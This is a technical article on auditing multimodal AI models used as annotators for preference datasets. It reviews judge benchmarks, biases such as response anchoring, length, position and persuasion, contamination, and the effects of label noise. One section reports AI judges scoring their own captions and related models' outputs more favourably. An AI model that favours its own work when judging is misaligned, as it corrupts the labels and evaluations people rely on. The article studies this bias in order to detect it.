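- RLHF-V has labels from human annotators.
- VLFeedback has labels from GPT-4V, although the benchmark's makers drew on a subset that people had verified.
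- RLAIF-V has labels from a model that assessed how faithful each answer was to the image.
- POVID has no annotator's verdict at all. Its makers took good image descriptions and planted errors in them to produce the worse answers.

So the 95% measures agreement with a mix of human votes, model verdicts and planted errors. Planted errors can be easy to spot. One POVID pair asks whether a girl and her horse are indoors, and the corrupted answer describes them strolling by a pond near a sandy beach. Two strong models' descriptions of the same photograph will rarely differ this obviously, so an annotator choosing between them may do much worse than 95%.

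### Mixing hard pairs with easy ones

A real dataset contains both kinds of pair, so its error rate depends on how many there are of each. Suppose that 20% of the pairs are hard and the annotator gets 62% of them right, and that it gets 95% of the other 80% right. The accuracies come from the results above, but the shares are invented. Then

overall accuracy = 0.20 × 0.62 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.884

In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, this annotator would produce 1,160 wrong labels. About two thirds of them (760) would be among the 2,000 hard pairs, and the other 400 would be among the 8,000 easy ones.

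Changing only the share of hard pairs gives quite different datasets:

| Share of hard pairs | Overall accuracy | Wrong labels in 10,000 | Wrong labels that fall among hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.4% | 665 | 29% |
| 20% | 88.4% | 1,160 | 66% |
| 50% | 78.5% | 2,150 | 88% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro's results on the random pairs give a rough upper limit on the share of hard pairs. If it made errors on 5% of all pairs and 38% of the hard ones, hard pairs could make up at most 13% of those datasets, even if it judged every other pair correctly. The example's 20% is therefore somewhat high for those datasets, but others may contain many more hard pairs. The share should grow as the models that write the answers improve, because obviously bad answers will become rarer.

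A benchmark can't measure how accurately a model labels somebody else's dataset. To find the overall accuracy, the builder has to draw pairs at random from their own data, have people label them, and compare those labels with the model's. Checking accuracy separately on pairs that seem likely to cause errors, such as those with objects half out of sight, then shows whether the errors cluster there. If a dataset description gave only an overall accuracy of 88%, readers would not learn that the labels on hard pairs were right only 62% of the time.

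### Multimodal RewardBench and its single figure

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs, chosen for breadth rather than to find cases on which judges fail. The pairs cover general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short questions about images.

For each general prompt, two models chosen at random from a set of six each wrote a response. Three experts decided whether each response was correct and which was better. If exactly one was correct, the pair tests whether a judge can recognise correctness. If both were correct or both were wrong, it tests whether the judge's preferences match people's. The researchers left out pairs on which the experts gave three different verdicts or most of them saw no difference.

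For knowledge and maths questions, a single model wrote ten responses to each question, and the researchers paired a response that reached the right answer with one that did not. Using the same model for both minimises differences in style. The researchers dropped the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time, which were about 20% of the total. They then dropped another 40% of the examples because experts found flaws in the reasoning behind the correct answers. This suggests that a correct final answer is weak evidence that the rest of a response is sound.

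People did not label the 2,790 coding, safety and short-question pairs, which make up more than half of this benchmark. Their labels came from existing answer keys, ready-made examples of good and bad code, or a similarity score for the code's output. For a short question about an image, the pair consists of the known answer and a wrong option that the researchers generated.

The best models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both scored 72.0%. The breakdown below, in per cent, comes from *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which compares the published scores with those of its own judges.

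| Category | Pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 623 | 62.6 | 63.5 | 62.6 |
| General preference | 654 | 67.8 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Knowledge | 630 | 73.9 | 66.3 | 72.0 |
| Maths | 514 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 67.6 |
| Coding | 582 | 65.1 | 55.5 | 62.1 |
| Safety: social bias | 508 | 76.8 | 94.5 | 74.8 |
| Short questions | 1,200 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
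| All, including toxicity | 5,211 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 71.5 |

The missing category contains 500 pairs on recognising hateful memes. Given the overall scores, each of the three models must have got about 60% of those right.

Claude and Gemini tie overall, but they are almost 10 points apart on coding and 18 points apart on social bias. For someone labelling open-ended answers, the most relevant category is probably general correctness, where one of two long responses contains an error. All three models scored only about 63% there. They did far better on short questions, where they choose between answers such as "four" and "three" with no other text. The same miscount is apparently harder to catch in a paragraph that also describes a polished table and a vase of flowers. Short questions make up 23% of the benchmark, so they raise the overall scores.

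In the social bias category, length can also affect how well a judge scores. A typical question shows a photograph of someone and asks "Is this person rich or poor?", and the correct response is that it is unclear. Li, Fan and colleagues trained several very small judges on image captions and altered copies of them, with nothing about social bias. Each judge was a single layer of weights that read the internal state of an unchanged Qwen3-VL model. The judge built on the 2-billion-parameter model still scored 99.8% on these pairs, while the one built on the 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%. The researchers traced the difference to length, which correlated with the two judges' scores in opposite directions.

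That accident reversed the overall ranking. The smaller judge scored 70.8% overall and the larger one 65.9%, but without the social bias pairs and the short questions, the larger one led by 65.8% to 60.2%. A dataset builder who chose by overall score would have picked the judge that was worse at scoring long answers.

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* organises its benchmark by judging ability rather than by subject, which is closer to what a dataset builder wants to know about an annotator.

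### Multimodal RewardBench 2 and newer judges

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) helps show progress between model generations because it tests old and new models on the same pairs. The models range from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. They judged 1,000 pairs in each of four tasks: generating an image from text, editing an image, writing a response that mixes text and pictures, and answering reasoning questions about images. Most of the judging therefore concerns pictures made by models. The reasoning task is the closest to ordinary preference data about images, although some of its responses also contain sketches.

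For the first three tasks, nine judge models compared every candidate pair in both orders. If at least 90% of the verdicts agreed, the researchers discarded the pair as too easy. Professional annotators then rated the remaining pairs, with three annotators per pair.

When nearly all the judges make the same mistake about a pair, their verdicts agree, so this filter removes the pair before anyone can notice the error. VL-RewardBench's filter keeps such pairs, and the benchmark consists largely of them. A higher score on one benchmark than on the other would be little evidence of progress, since each leaves out much of what the other contains.

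For the reasoning pairs, which needed no such filter, three people checked each response to a question with a known answer. The better response in a pair had a correct answer and reasoning that all three accepted. In 676 pairs the other response gave a wrong answer, and in 324 it gave the correct answer with reasoning that all three found seriously faulty.

Every judge received each pair in both orders, and each order counted separately, so a model that always picked the first response would score 50%.

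| Judge | Image generation | Image editing | Mixed text and pictures | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4 | 57.1 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.9 |

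These results are evidence of progress on the reasoning pairs, where GPT-4o was barely better than guessing but GPT-5 reached 70.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 79.5%. Evidence from 2024 that multimodal models judge badly therefore does not apply to the best models of late 2025, at least on this kind of material. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open model in the test on average, was still close to guessing on reasoning, so which model is used as the annotator matters more than when it was released.

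The nine filtering judges included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro, which could have affected the three models' relative scores on the first three tasks. This can't explain Gemini 3 Pro's largest lead, which is on the reasoning pairs. Its smaller leads are less certain. With 1,000 pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of nearly three points, which is more than the 1.1-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on image editing.

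The 350 reasoning pairs in which both responses are plain text are the most similar to answers A and B about the dining room. When one response had the wrong final answer, Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly in 82.5% of cases, GPT-5 in 80.3% and GPT-4o in 56.5%. When both final answers were right and only the reasoning differed, the figures were 75.5%, 75.9% and 55.8%. The averages for the whole task also include pairs in which only one response contains a picture, and in those pairs the judges tend to prefer the response with the picture.

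Agreement with people also depends on whether the two responses come from the same model. In image generation, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from two different models but on only 70.4% of pairs from the same model. For responses that mix text and pictures, GPT-5 agreed on 82.1% and 69.4%, respectively. Two responses from the same model tend to differ in smaller ways. Gemini 3 Pro showed almost no gap on reasoning, possibly because a right and a wrong answer differ just as much when they come from the same model. Anyone who plans to build a dataset by sampling one model several times per prompt should test the annotator on pairs made that way, because a test on pairs from different models may overstate how often it agrees with people.

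### What the human figure measures

Hu and colleagues compare their judges' scores with a figure of more than 90% for humans. That figure comes from the final pairs in the first three tasks, on which annotators agreed with one another 95.6% of the time, excluding ties. But the researchers had already removed pairs if the annotators' ratings were far apart or averaged close to the middle of the scale, or if the majority saw a tie. About half of the rated pairs remained.

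Selection like this raises agreement even if people have no real preference. If three annotators tossed a coin for every pair, all three would agree on about a quarter of the pairs. Keeping only those pairs would produce a dataset with 100% agreement. Hu and colleagues used milder rules, and their annotators did not choose at random, but their selection also raises agreement.

The first filter also widens the gap, by lowering the models' scores. It removed pairs that the judge models classed as obvious, many of which they presumably got right. The benchmark therefore keeps the pairs on which people agree and models do not. This makes it useful for comparing judges, but the gap between 76% and 95% is larger than it would be on a random sample of the same material.

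The earlier human figures, 73% for the InstructGPT labellers and 76% for VLFeedback, also don't allow a fair comparison with Gemini 3 Pro, because they come from other tasks and from less heavily filtered pairs. In a fair comparison, one annotator and the model would each predict the verdict of the other annotators on every pair, including those a benchmark would discard.

It makes sense for a benchmark to discard pairs on which people disagree, because they have no right answer to score a model against. But a model used to label a preference dataset will still pick a winner in such pairs unless ties are allowed. The benchmark never counts these labels as errors, and in the training data they look the same as reliable ones.

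### When the test pairs are also training data

A judge may also do well on a benchmark because it was trained on some of the same material. The datasets behind VL-RewardBench are public, and developers also use them to train judges.

In October 2026, Li, Fan and colleagues checked whether benchmark pairs overlapped with training data. They compared image fingerprints, which reveal near-identical pictures, and searched for identical prompts. About 26% of the pairs in the released version of VL-RewardBench (326 of 1,247) overlapped with RLAIF-V's training data. Multimodal RewardBench had only 18 such pairs.

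Models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored about 80% on the overlapping pairs, while models that had never seen the data scored 60% to 64%. The advantage disappeared on the other 921 pairs. The table shows the effect on two judges built on the same 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, each trained on 15,000 pairs.

| Training | All 1,247 pairs | 921 pairs without overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Whole language model trained on RLAIF-V pairs | 73.5% | 72.7% |
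| One added layer trained on captions with an altered word | 70.9% | 74.7% |

Removing the overlapping pairs lowered the RLAIF-V judge's score by less than a point but raised the other judge's by almost four, which reversed their ranking. The other judge gained because the overlapping pairs are unusually hard for a model that hasn't trained on them. The RLAIF-V judge's small drop therefore understates how much the overlap affected the comparison. Each result comes from a single training run and the final gap is only two points, so this is weak evidence that the other judge is better. It is much stronger evidence that the RLAIF-V judge's original lead was not real.

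The check covered only RLAIF-V. A judge trained on VLFeedback, WildVision, POVID or RLHF-V could have the same advantage on other parts of the benchmark. Outsiders can't run this check on commercial models, because their developers rarely publish their training data. The builder can avoid the problem by labelling new pairs from their own material, provided those pairs stay private and out of the training set.

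Training data that resembles the test can raise a score even when the two don't overlap. The largest judge of this family, built on Qwen3-VL-32B and trained on altered captions, scored 72.4% on all of VL-RewardBench, ahead of GPT-4o's 65.8%. It got 81.0% of the hallucination pairs right but only 47.5% of the general ones. Some of those hallucination pairs came from POVID, whose planted errors are much like the altered captions. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the judge scored 59.9%, just ahead of GPT-4o's 59.7%, while the ordinary Qwen3-VL-32B, prompted to act as a judge, scored 64.6%.

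### Harder inputs

Difficulty varies a great deal even within one task. In the image-editing part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 84.6% of pairs and GPT-5 on 83.3% when the edit mainly involved putting text into a picture. When the edit combined two or three input pictures, agreement was 68.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 71.1% for GPT-5. Judging a combined picture requires keeping track of what came from each input, which is harder than checking a poster for a misspelt word.

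More pictures do not always make judging harder, though. Qwen3-VL-32B chose correctly on 71.5% of the reasoning questions in a multi-image set. Its weakest result was 45.9%, on questions that require searching an image for a detail. That set has only 37 pairs, so the true figure could easily be 60%, but finding the half-hidden chair is this kind of task.

Hu and colleagues list video, audio, longer conversations and the work of AI agents as possible extensions of their benchmark. An annotator that scores 76% on the current benchmark may not score as well on recordings of computer use or day-long footage. The decisive evidence in these recordings may last only a few seconds, and the annotator has to find it before it can compare the answers.

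## Finding the errors a model repeats

An overall accuracy figure doesn't reveal a mistake that the annotator makes every time. To find such a mistake, a builder can change only one thing in the input and compare the verdicts. Some changes, such as swapping the order of two answers, shouldn't affect the verdict, while others, such as replacing the photograph with an unrelated one, should.

### Misreading the image

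On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o-mini chose the wrong answer in 67.9% of pairs about whether an object is in the picture, while the average error on the reasoning pairs was 41.8%. Judges may be worse at reading images than at following arguments, but these figures can't establish that. Li and colleagues filtered the object pairs, but not the reasoning pairs, for model failures, so the object pairs would show more errors even if both kinds of judgement were equally hard.

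A cleaner test changes a single visible fact. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* compares correct answers with copies in which a generative model altered a detail, such as a colour, a count or a position, but kept the wording and reasoning plausible. For the dining room, the test would compare "There are four chairs, all around the table" with "There are three chairs, all around the table."

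The researchers also asked each judge directly about the image. If a judge answered that question wrongly and also failed to prefer the correct response, they counted the error as a misreading. If it answered correctly but still misjudged the pair, they concluded that it had relied on the response's description instead of its own reading of the image, an error they call "response anchoring".

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Errors from misreading | Errors from anchoring |
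|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Flex-Judge is an open model trained to judge, and the last row shows the same model after the researchers trained it further. For the first two judges, more than half of the errors came from anchoring, and better vision alone would not have removed those errors. The split is approximate because a judge that misreads the input can still guess the right answer to a direct question, which makes its error look like anchoring.

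Judges found the wrong answer much more easily when its reasoning was also damaged. The untrained judges were right more than 80% of the time in that case, but their accuracy dropped by over 10% when only the visual detail was wrong. Tests that use clumsy wrong answers will therefore overestimate how well an annotator checks fluent ones.

### Training a judge to check what it sees

To correct these errors, the researchers built a training set from MMPR, an existing multimodal preference dataset. They kept the preferred response to each question and generated two worse versions, one with an altered visual detail and one with both an altered detail and damaged reasoning. An automatic check compared each altered answer with the known answer and discarded it if the change had not worked. The final training set had about 3,000 examples.

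The correct order is known in advance: the original response, then the one with only a visual error, then the one with both errors. The judge has to check the image to put the original first, because the response with only a visual error reads just as well.

The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each example, the judge writes several verdicts, each ranking the three responses. A verdict's reward works out as the share of the three possible pairs that it puts in the right order, so it can be 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0. A verdict in an invalid format gets 0. GRPO then compares each reward with the others in the group:

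advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four verdicts receive rewards of 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The mean is 2/3 and the standard deviation is 0.236, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first verdict more likely and the last one less likely.

This reduced Flex-Judge's errors on the altered answers from 23.5% to 14.3%. Anchoring errors fell by almost half and misreadings by less than a third, which suggests that the training mainly taught the model to use what it could already detect. However, the test used the same kind of planted error as the training data, so some of the gain may come from recognising such edits. Errors that models make naturally could be harder to catch.

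Agreement with people improved less. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained Flex-Judge on 10,000 examples of each kind and measured the results on Chen and colleagues' benchmark:

| Training data and reward | Correlation with human scores | Pair accuracy, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.404 | 0.623 |
| Ordinary MMPR pairs | 0.454 | 0.641 |
| Altered responses, rewarded by pair | 0.458 | 0.644 |
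| Altered responses, rewarded by ranking | 0.476 | 0.648 |

Ordinary preference pairs produced most of the improvement in both columns. The altered responses added very little until the researchers also changed the reward.

The paper's claim that its judge matches GPT-4o at scoring is also doubtful. The paper reports an average correlation across the 14 datasets of 0.439 for GPT-4o and 0.466 for its trained judge. GPT-4o's figure is the plain mean of its results, but the plain mean of the trained judge's results is only 0.350. The method seems useful against one specific error, but the evidence that it produces a generally better judge is much weaker.

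### Taking the evidence away

Removing the image can also show whether an annotator relies on it. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) did this with 26 models, several of them both with and without extended reasoning. Each judge scored an answer from 1 to 10, then scored it again after a change to the image or the question. The benchmark has 1,804 samples, about 200 for each of nine changes.

Five of the changes remove or contradict the evidence for the answer, so the score should fall. The researchers replaced the image with a black one, deleted the question, did both at once, swapped in an unrelated question, or swapped in an unrelated image. They measured the drop as a share of the largest possible drop:

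drop = max(0, original score − new score) / (original score − 1)

A fall from 8 to 3 gives 5/7, or 0.71. The table shows the averages for four of the changes.

| Judge | Black image | Black image, no question | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.988 | 0.955 | 0.982 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.917 | 0.959 | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.200 | 0.296 | 1.000 |
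| GPT-5 mini | 0.112 | 0.337 | 0.185 | 0.991 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, without reasoning | 0.237 | 0.642 | 0.648 | 0.988 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.223 | 0.208 | 0.989 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.238 | 0.420 | 0.452 | 0.958 |
| Average of all judges tested | 0.287 | 0.547 | 0.516 | 0.976 |

Nearly every judge marked an answer down heavily when it belonged to a different question, but many lowered their scores far less when the image was missing or wrong. The differences between developers are large, even among the strongest models of late 2025. When the image was unrelated, Gemini 3 Pro lowered its scores almost as far as possible, while GPT-5.1 lowered its scores by less than a third of the possible amount.

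Deleting only the question produced an average drop of 0.317, but this result is harder to interpret because the answer often makes the question obvious. In one example, the answer gives the size on the tag of a shirt with white text on a black background. A judge can infer the question and check the tag, so a high score may be reasonable.

A small drop doesn't always mean that the judge ignored the picture. In one case, the answer added up figures from a financial report, and the researchers replaced the report with a photograph of elephants. The judge's written feedback correctly described the photograph as unrelated, but the judge treated the mismatch as unimportant and assessed only whether the answer was internally consistent.

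The original prompt also forced judges to give a number even when they had nothing to judge. Lee and colleagues repeated the test on three models, this time allowing them to decline. GPT-5 mini declined in 87.3% of cases when both the image and the question were missing, but in only 8.8% with a black image and 4.0% with an unrelated one. Forced scoring therefore explains much of GPT-5 mini's leniency when both were missing, but very little when only the image was missing or wrong.

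These figures show how readily an annotator accepts claims that it can't verify. They aren't error rates for preference labels, since a normal dataset includes the right images. A lenient annotator may still use the image when it is there, but a builder should check that it does before relying on its labels.

The other four changes should not affect the score. The researchers added a description of the image to the question, added an unrelated image to a text-only question, altered the image's appearance, or wrote words from the question onto the image. They measured stability as 1 minus the ratio of the change in score to the largest possible change. Average stability ranged from 0.835 for altered appearance to 0.905 for an unrelated image.

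For an answer that originally scored 8, a stability of 0.835 means a change of about 1.2 points. Much of that may be noise. The average variance between repeated runs on the same input was 0.8, which implies that two runs typically differ by about one point. One of the changes in appearance was mirroring the image, which can reverse the correct answer to a question about left and right. This part of the benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of bias than the tests with missing images.

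A prompt that told GPT-5 mini to inspect each input separately before reaching a verdict helped somewhat. The average score drop rose from 0.111 to 0.372 for a black image and from 0.183 to 0.399 for an unrelated image. But the drop for an unrelated question fell from 0.995 to 0.852, and the model's scores became slightly less stable.

### Explanations that sound right

Many answers in preference datasets include explanations, which can make a wrong answer more convincing. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, isolated this effect by changing the explanation while keeping the image, question and answer fixed. Their main test has 180 questions about medical images, charts and scenes likely to cause hallucinations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly.

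Fourteen models judged each answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct, without seeing the known answer. They judged each answer by itself, with a plain justification, with a chain of reasoning, and with arguments written using 41 persuasion techniques. The table shows rejection rates, in per cent, for some of the models.

| Judge | Wrong answers, alone | Wrong answers, justified | Correct answers, alone | Correct answers, justified |
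|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5 | 67.7 | 9.5 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6 | 33.0 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1 | 38.5 | 22.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.8 | 26.0 | 27.4 | 9.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7 | 10.4 | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| Average of 14 judges | 42.4 | 29.7 | 23.3 | 12.6 |

Models rejected wrong answers less often when a plain justification was added, by 12.7 points on average. The drop was 13.8 points with chains of reasoning and 12.5 with deliberate persuasion, so ordinary explanations misled the models about as much as rhetoric did. The open models were affected most. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they came with explanations, although Luna became more accepting on a separate set of questions.

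Explanations also made judges accept more correct answers, so Cai and colleagues asked whether the judges had become worse at telling right from wrong or simply more willing to accept anything. They used two measures from signal detection theory, which separates these possibilities:

discrimination = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(correct answers rejected)

criterion = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(correct answers rejected)]

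Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. Higher discrimination means the judge is better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and a lower criterion means it accepts answers more readily. With the average rates from the table, discrimination is 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with them, while the criterion falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The study's own calculation, made separately for each judge, also shows a clear shift towards acceptance and no clear change in discrimination.

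This shift barely shows in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points because the judges' extra mistakes on wrong answers were largely offset by fewer mistakes on correct ones. An audit should therefore report accuracy separately for correct and wrong answers.

The explanation has this effect only if it supports the specific answer. Generic text with no relevant content made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. After reading a plausible explanation, judges accepted 36–39% of the answers they had earlier called definitely incorrect, compared with 10% after reading generic text.

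Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from persuasive explanations. On 70 easy questions, which the judges answered with 93.2% accuracy, persuasive explanations reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. A visual cue could strengthen the effect. On a separate set of questions about everyday scenes, judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers shown alone and 57.5% of those shown with a plain justification. Drawing a red box around the object named in the answer lowered the rate to 50.3%, even though the box only showed where the wrong object was.

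If both responses in a preference pair contain explanations, the explanations should raise both scores and may leave their order unchanged. The risk of ranking them wrongly is greater when a short correct answer is paired with a well-explained wrong one. The study scored answers one at a time, so it didn't test this directly. But when the researchers merged the answer and explanation into one open response, as most preference datasets do, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 20–23% of the scale, compared with about 14% in the main test.

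### Longer answers

In 2024, Chen and colleagues found that lengthening an answer raised GPT-4V's score for it by 0.6 points and Gemini's by 0.75 points on the five-point scale. Gains this large can easily turn a tie into a preference for the longer response.

The scoring prompt probably contributed, because its criteria included comprehensiveness and level of detail. Builders who care more about a correct count than a fuller description need to say so in the prompt, then test whether it makes a difference.

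To test the effect of length separately from useful detail, Lee and colleagues wrote a longer version of each of 200 responses, adding redundant or filler sentences that left its meaning unchanged. Judges compared the two versions in both orders, and the researchers counted how often the judges preferred the original. Across five multimodal models, length was a bigger problem than position, and some judges strongly favoured the padded versions. The preference for longer answers therefore persisted after the models of 2024.

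Dataset builders can easily repeat this test on their own data. In the dining room example, they would add "The room contains chairs, and the number of chairs can be counted" to one of two identical answers. If an annotator regularly picks the padded copy, its preference has nothing to do with the image.

### The order of the answers

The clearest example of position bias is in Chen and colleagues' ranking task, where LLaVA returned the order ABCD in 88.2% of cases. Random ranking would produce ABCD 4.2% of the time. LLaVA had largely copied the order in the prompt, so its rankings contained almost no information about quality.

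Swapping the two responses reveals the same problem in pair comparison. If the annotator chooses the first response both times, its choice depends on position. Lee and colleagues ran this test on 200 samples with five newer multimodal models, and the results varied widely, so a builder can't assume that a recent model is free of the bias.

Swapping the order of the two responses also gives a minimum error rate. Suppose an annotator changes its preference in 20% of pairs when the order is swapped. If each of those pairs has a correct label, one of its two verdicts must be wrong, so labelling every pair once in a random order would mislabel about 10% of all pairs from this cause alone. Agreement between the two orders doesn't prove that a label is correct, because an annotator that misses the half-hidden chair will miss it in both. Swapping can also serve as a remedy, but here it is used to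 measure the problem.

### A model's own answers

An annotator may also favour its own responses. Lee and colleagues found that judges tended to score their own responses more favourably, but comparing average scores can't fully separate favouritism from quality, because a model that gives its own responses high scores may simply write better ones.

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, developed Philautia-Eval to separate the two. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions, including its own, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, producing 1,296,000 scores.

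The method starts with a table of average scores, with one row for each model that wrote captions and one column for each model that judged them. Two adjustments follow:

1. In each column, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. This removes differences in how generous the judges are. DeepSeek-VL2's average score was 0.819 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Molmo's was 0.490, so a raw score of 0.7 would be low from one and high from the other.
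2. In each row, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation again. If all the judges rate a model's captions highly, this adjustment treats the shared praise as quality and removes it.

The remaining score measures how far one judge's opinion of a model differs from the other judges' opinions of it. Suppose that, after the first adjustment, a model's captions average 0.8 across the judges, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the model gives its own captions 1.2, its self-preference score is (1.2 − 0.8)/0.2 = 2.

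All twelve models had positive self-preference scores, both with and without references. If the models had not favoured themselves, about half of the scores should have been negative. The table shows six of the twelve models.

| Model | Without references | With references |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.03 | 3.02 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.84 | 2.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.12 | 0.49 |
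| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 0.86 | 2.62 |

Scoring without references is closer to ordinary preference labelling. With twelve judges, the highest possible score is √11, or 3.32, so InternVL2.5-8B stood out from the others almost as much as a single judge can. The score measures how unusual a judge's opinion is, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the judge gave its own captions many extra points.

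The choice of judges also affects the self-preference score. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions exceptionally low, which widened the spread of ratings for those captions and made Qwen's self-preference look smaller. Without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen's self-preference score with references rose from 0.49 to 0.93.

The researchers suspect that models favour text to which they assign a high probability. Another possible cause is that a model misreads an image the same way when writing and when judging. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described pieces of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. As a judge, it gave this caption a perfect score, while most of the other models scored it below their own averages. Gemini may have favoured familiar wording, or it may have mistaken the wood for beehives both times. Philautia-Eval can't distinguish these explanations, but either would produce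 a wrong label.

A similar clue comes from the study of explanations, in which GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the answers in the main test. As a judge, it rejected only 17.7% of its own wrong answers when they had no explanation, the lowest rate of the fourteen judges.

Related models may share preferences too. Four of the twelve models use language models from the Qwen family, and 9 of the 12 scores they gave one another were positive. If each score were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least nine would be positive about 7% of the time, so this is only suggestive. LLaVA-1.5 gave scores of 1.40 and 1.30 to two later LLaVA models, which inherited some of its components or training data. Koyama and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly preferred each other, but the cause is unknown because OpenAI doesn't disclose GPT-4o's architecture or training data.

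The study covered only short captions, so the size of the bias may differ for longer answers to questions, but dataset builders still have good reason to be careful when an annotator model compares its own responses, or those of a closely related model, with responses from other models.

### An audit before labelling begins

A builder can look for all these errors in about 200 pairs drawn at random from the dataset's own material. People should label the pairs first, which would take one person less than four hours at the speed of VL-RewardBench's checkers. The annotator then judges the same pairs under the following conditions, in the format planned for the real dataset:

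1. **Repeat the original input.** The share of verdicts that change is the noise level. Later changes in verdict are evidence of bias only if they exceed it.
2. **Swap the two responses.** Count how often the annotator chooses the same position instead of the same response.
3. **Remove the image, then replace it with one from another pair.** Let the annotator decline. If it keeps choosing the same responses with confidence, check whether those pairs need the image at all. If they do, the annotator is probably judging from the text.
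4. **Change one visible fact in a correct response.** Ask the annotator to compare the two versions, and separately ask it about that fact. The two answers help to distinguish misreading from anchoring.
5. **Pad the worse response with filler.** Count how many verdicts move from the better response to the padded one.
6. **Add a plausible explanation to the worse response.** Leave its answer unchanged. Then do the same for the better response, and record the effects on correct and incorrect answers separately.
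7. **Group the original verdicts by the model that wrote each response.** If people prefer the annotator's own responses in 55% of pairs and the annotator prefers them in 70%, the 15-point gap suggests favouritism or a shared misreading.

With 200 pairs, a measured rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. A sample of that size is enough to find a large repeated error, but not to choose between two annotators whose rates differ by three points. If one kind of material, such as screenshots or crowded rooms, accounts for many of the errors, the builder should draw another sample from that material and repeat the relevant checks.

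## Estimating what wrong labels do to a trained judge

If an audit finds that an annotator mislabels 15% of pairs, a judge trained on those labels may still be right far more than 85% of the time, or it may repeat most of the mistakes. The outcome depends on whether the judge can predict the errors from the prompt, the image and the responses. It learns to repeat the errors it can predict, while the others only slow its learning.

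### Random errors cost data

Let q be the probability that people prefer response A to response B. An annotator shares their preferences but reverses each label with probability e, whatever the pair contains. Response A then gets the label in two ways: people prefer A and the label is right, or they prefer B and the label is reversed. The probability that the label favours A is

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = e + (1 − 2e)q

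Subtracting one half gives

observed probability − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(q − 1/2)

As long as e is below one half, the labels favour the same answer that people do, but less strongly. If 90% of people prefer the answer with four chairs and e is 20%, the labels favour that answer 74% of the time. With enough such labels, a judge trained with the Bradley–Terry loss would learn a score difference of 1.05 instead of 2.20, and would still put the right answer first.

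Correcting for wrong labels requires more data. A share p measured from n independent labels has variance p(1 − p)/n. To recover the true share q, the builder subtracts the error rate e from the observed share and divides by 1 − 2e, which multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − 2e)². When q is near 0.5, p(1 − p) is about 1/4 with or without errors, so the builder needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels for the same precision.

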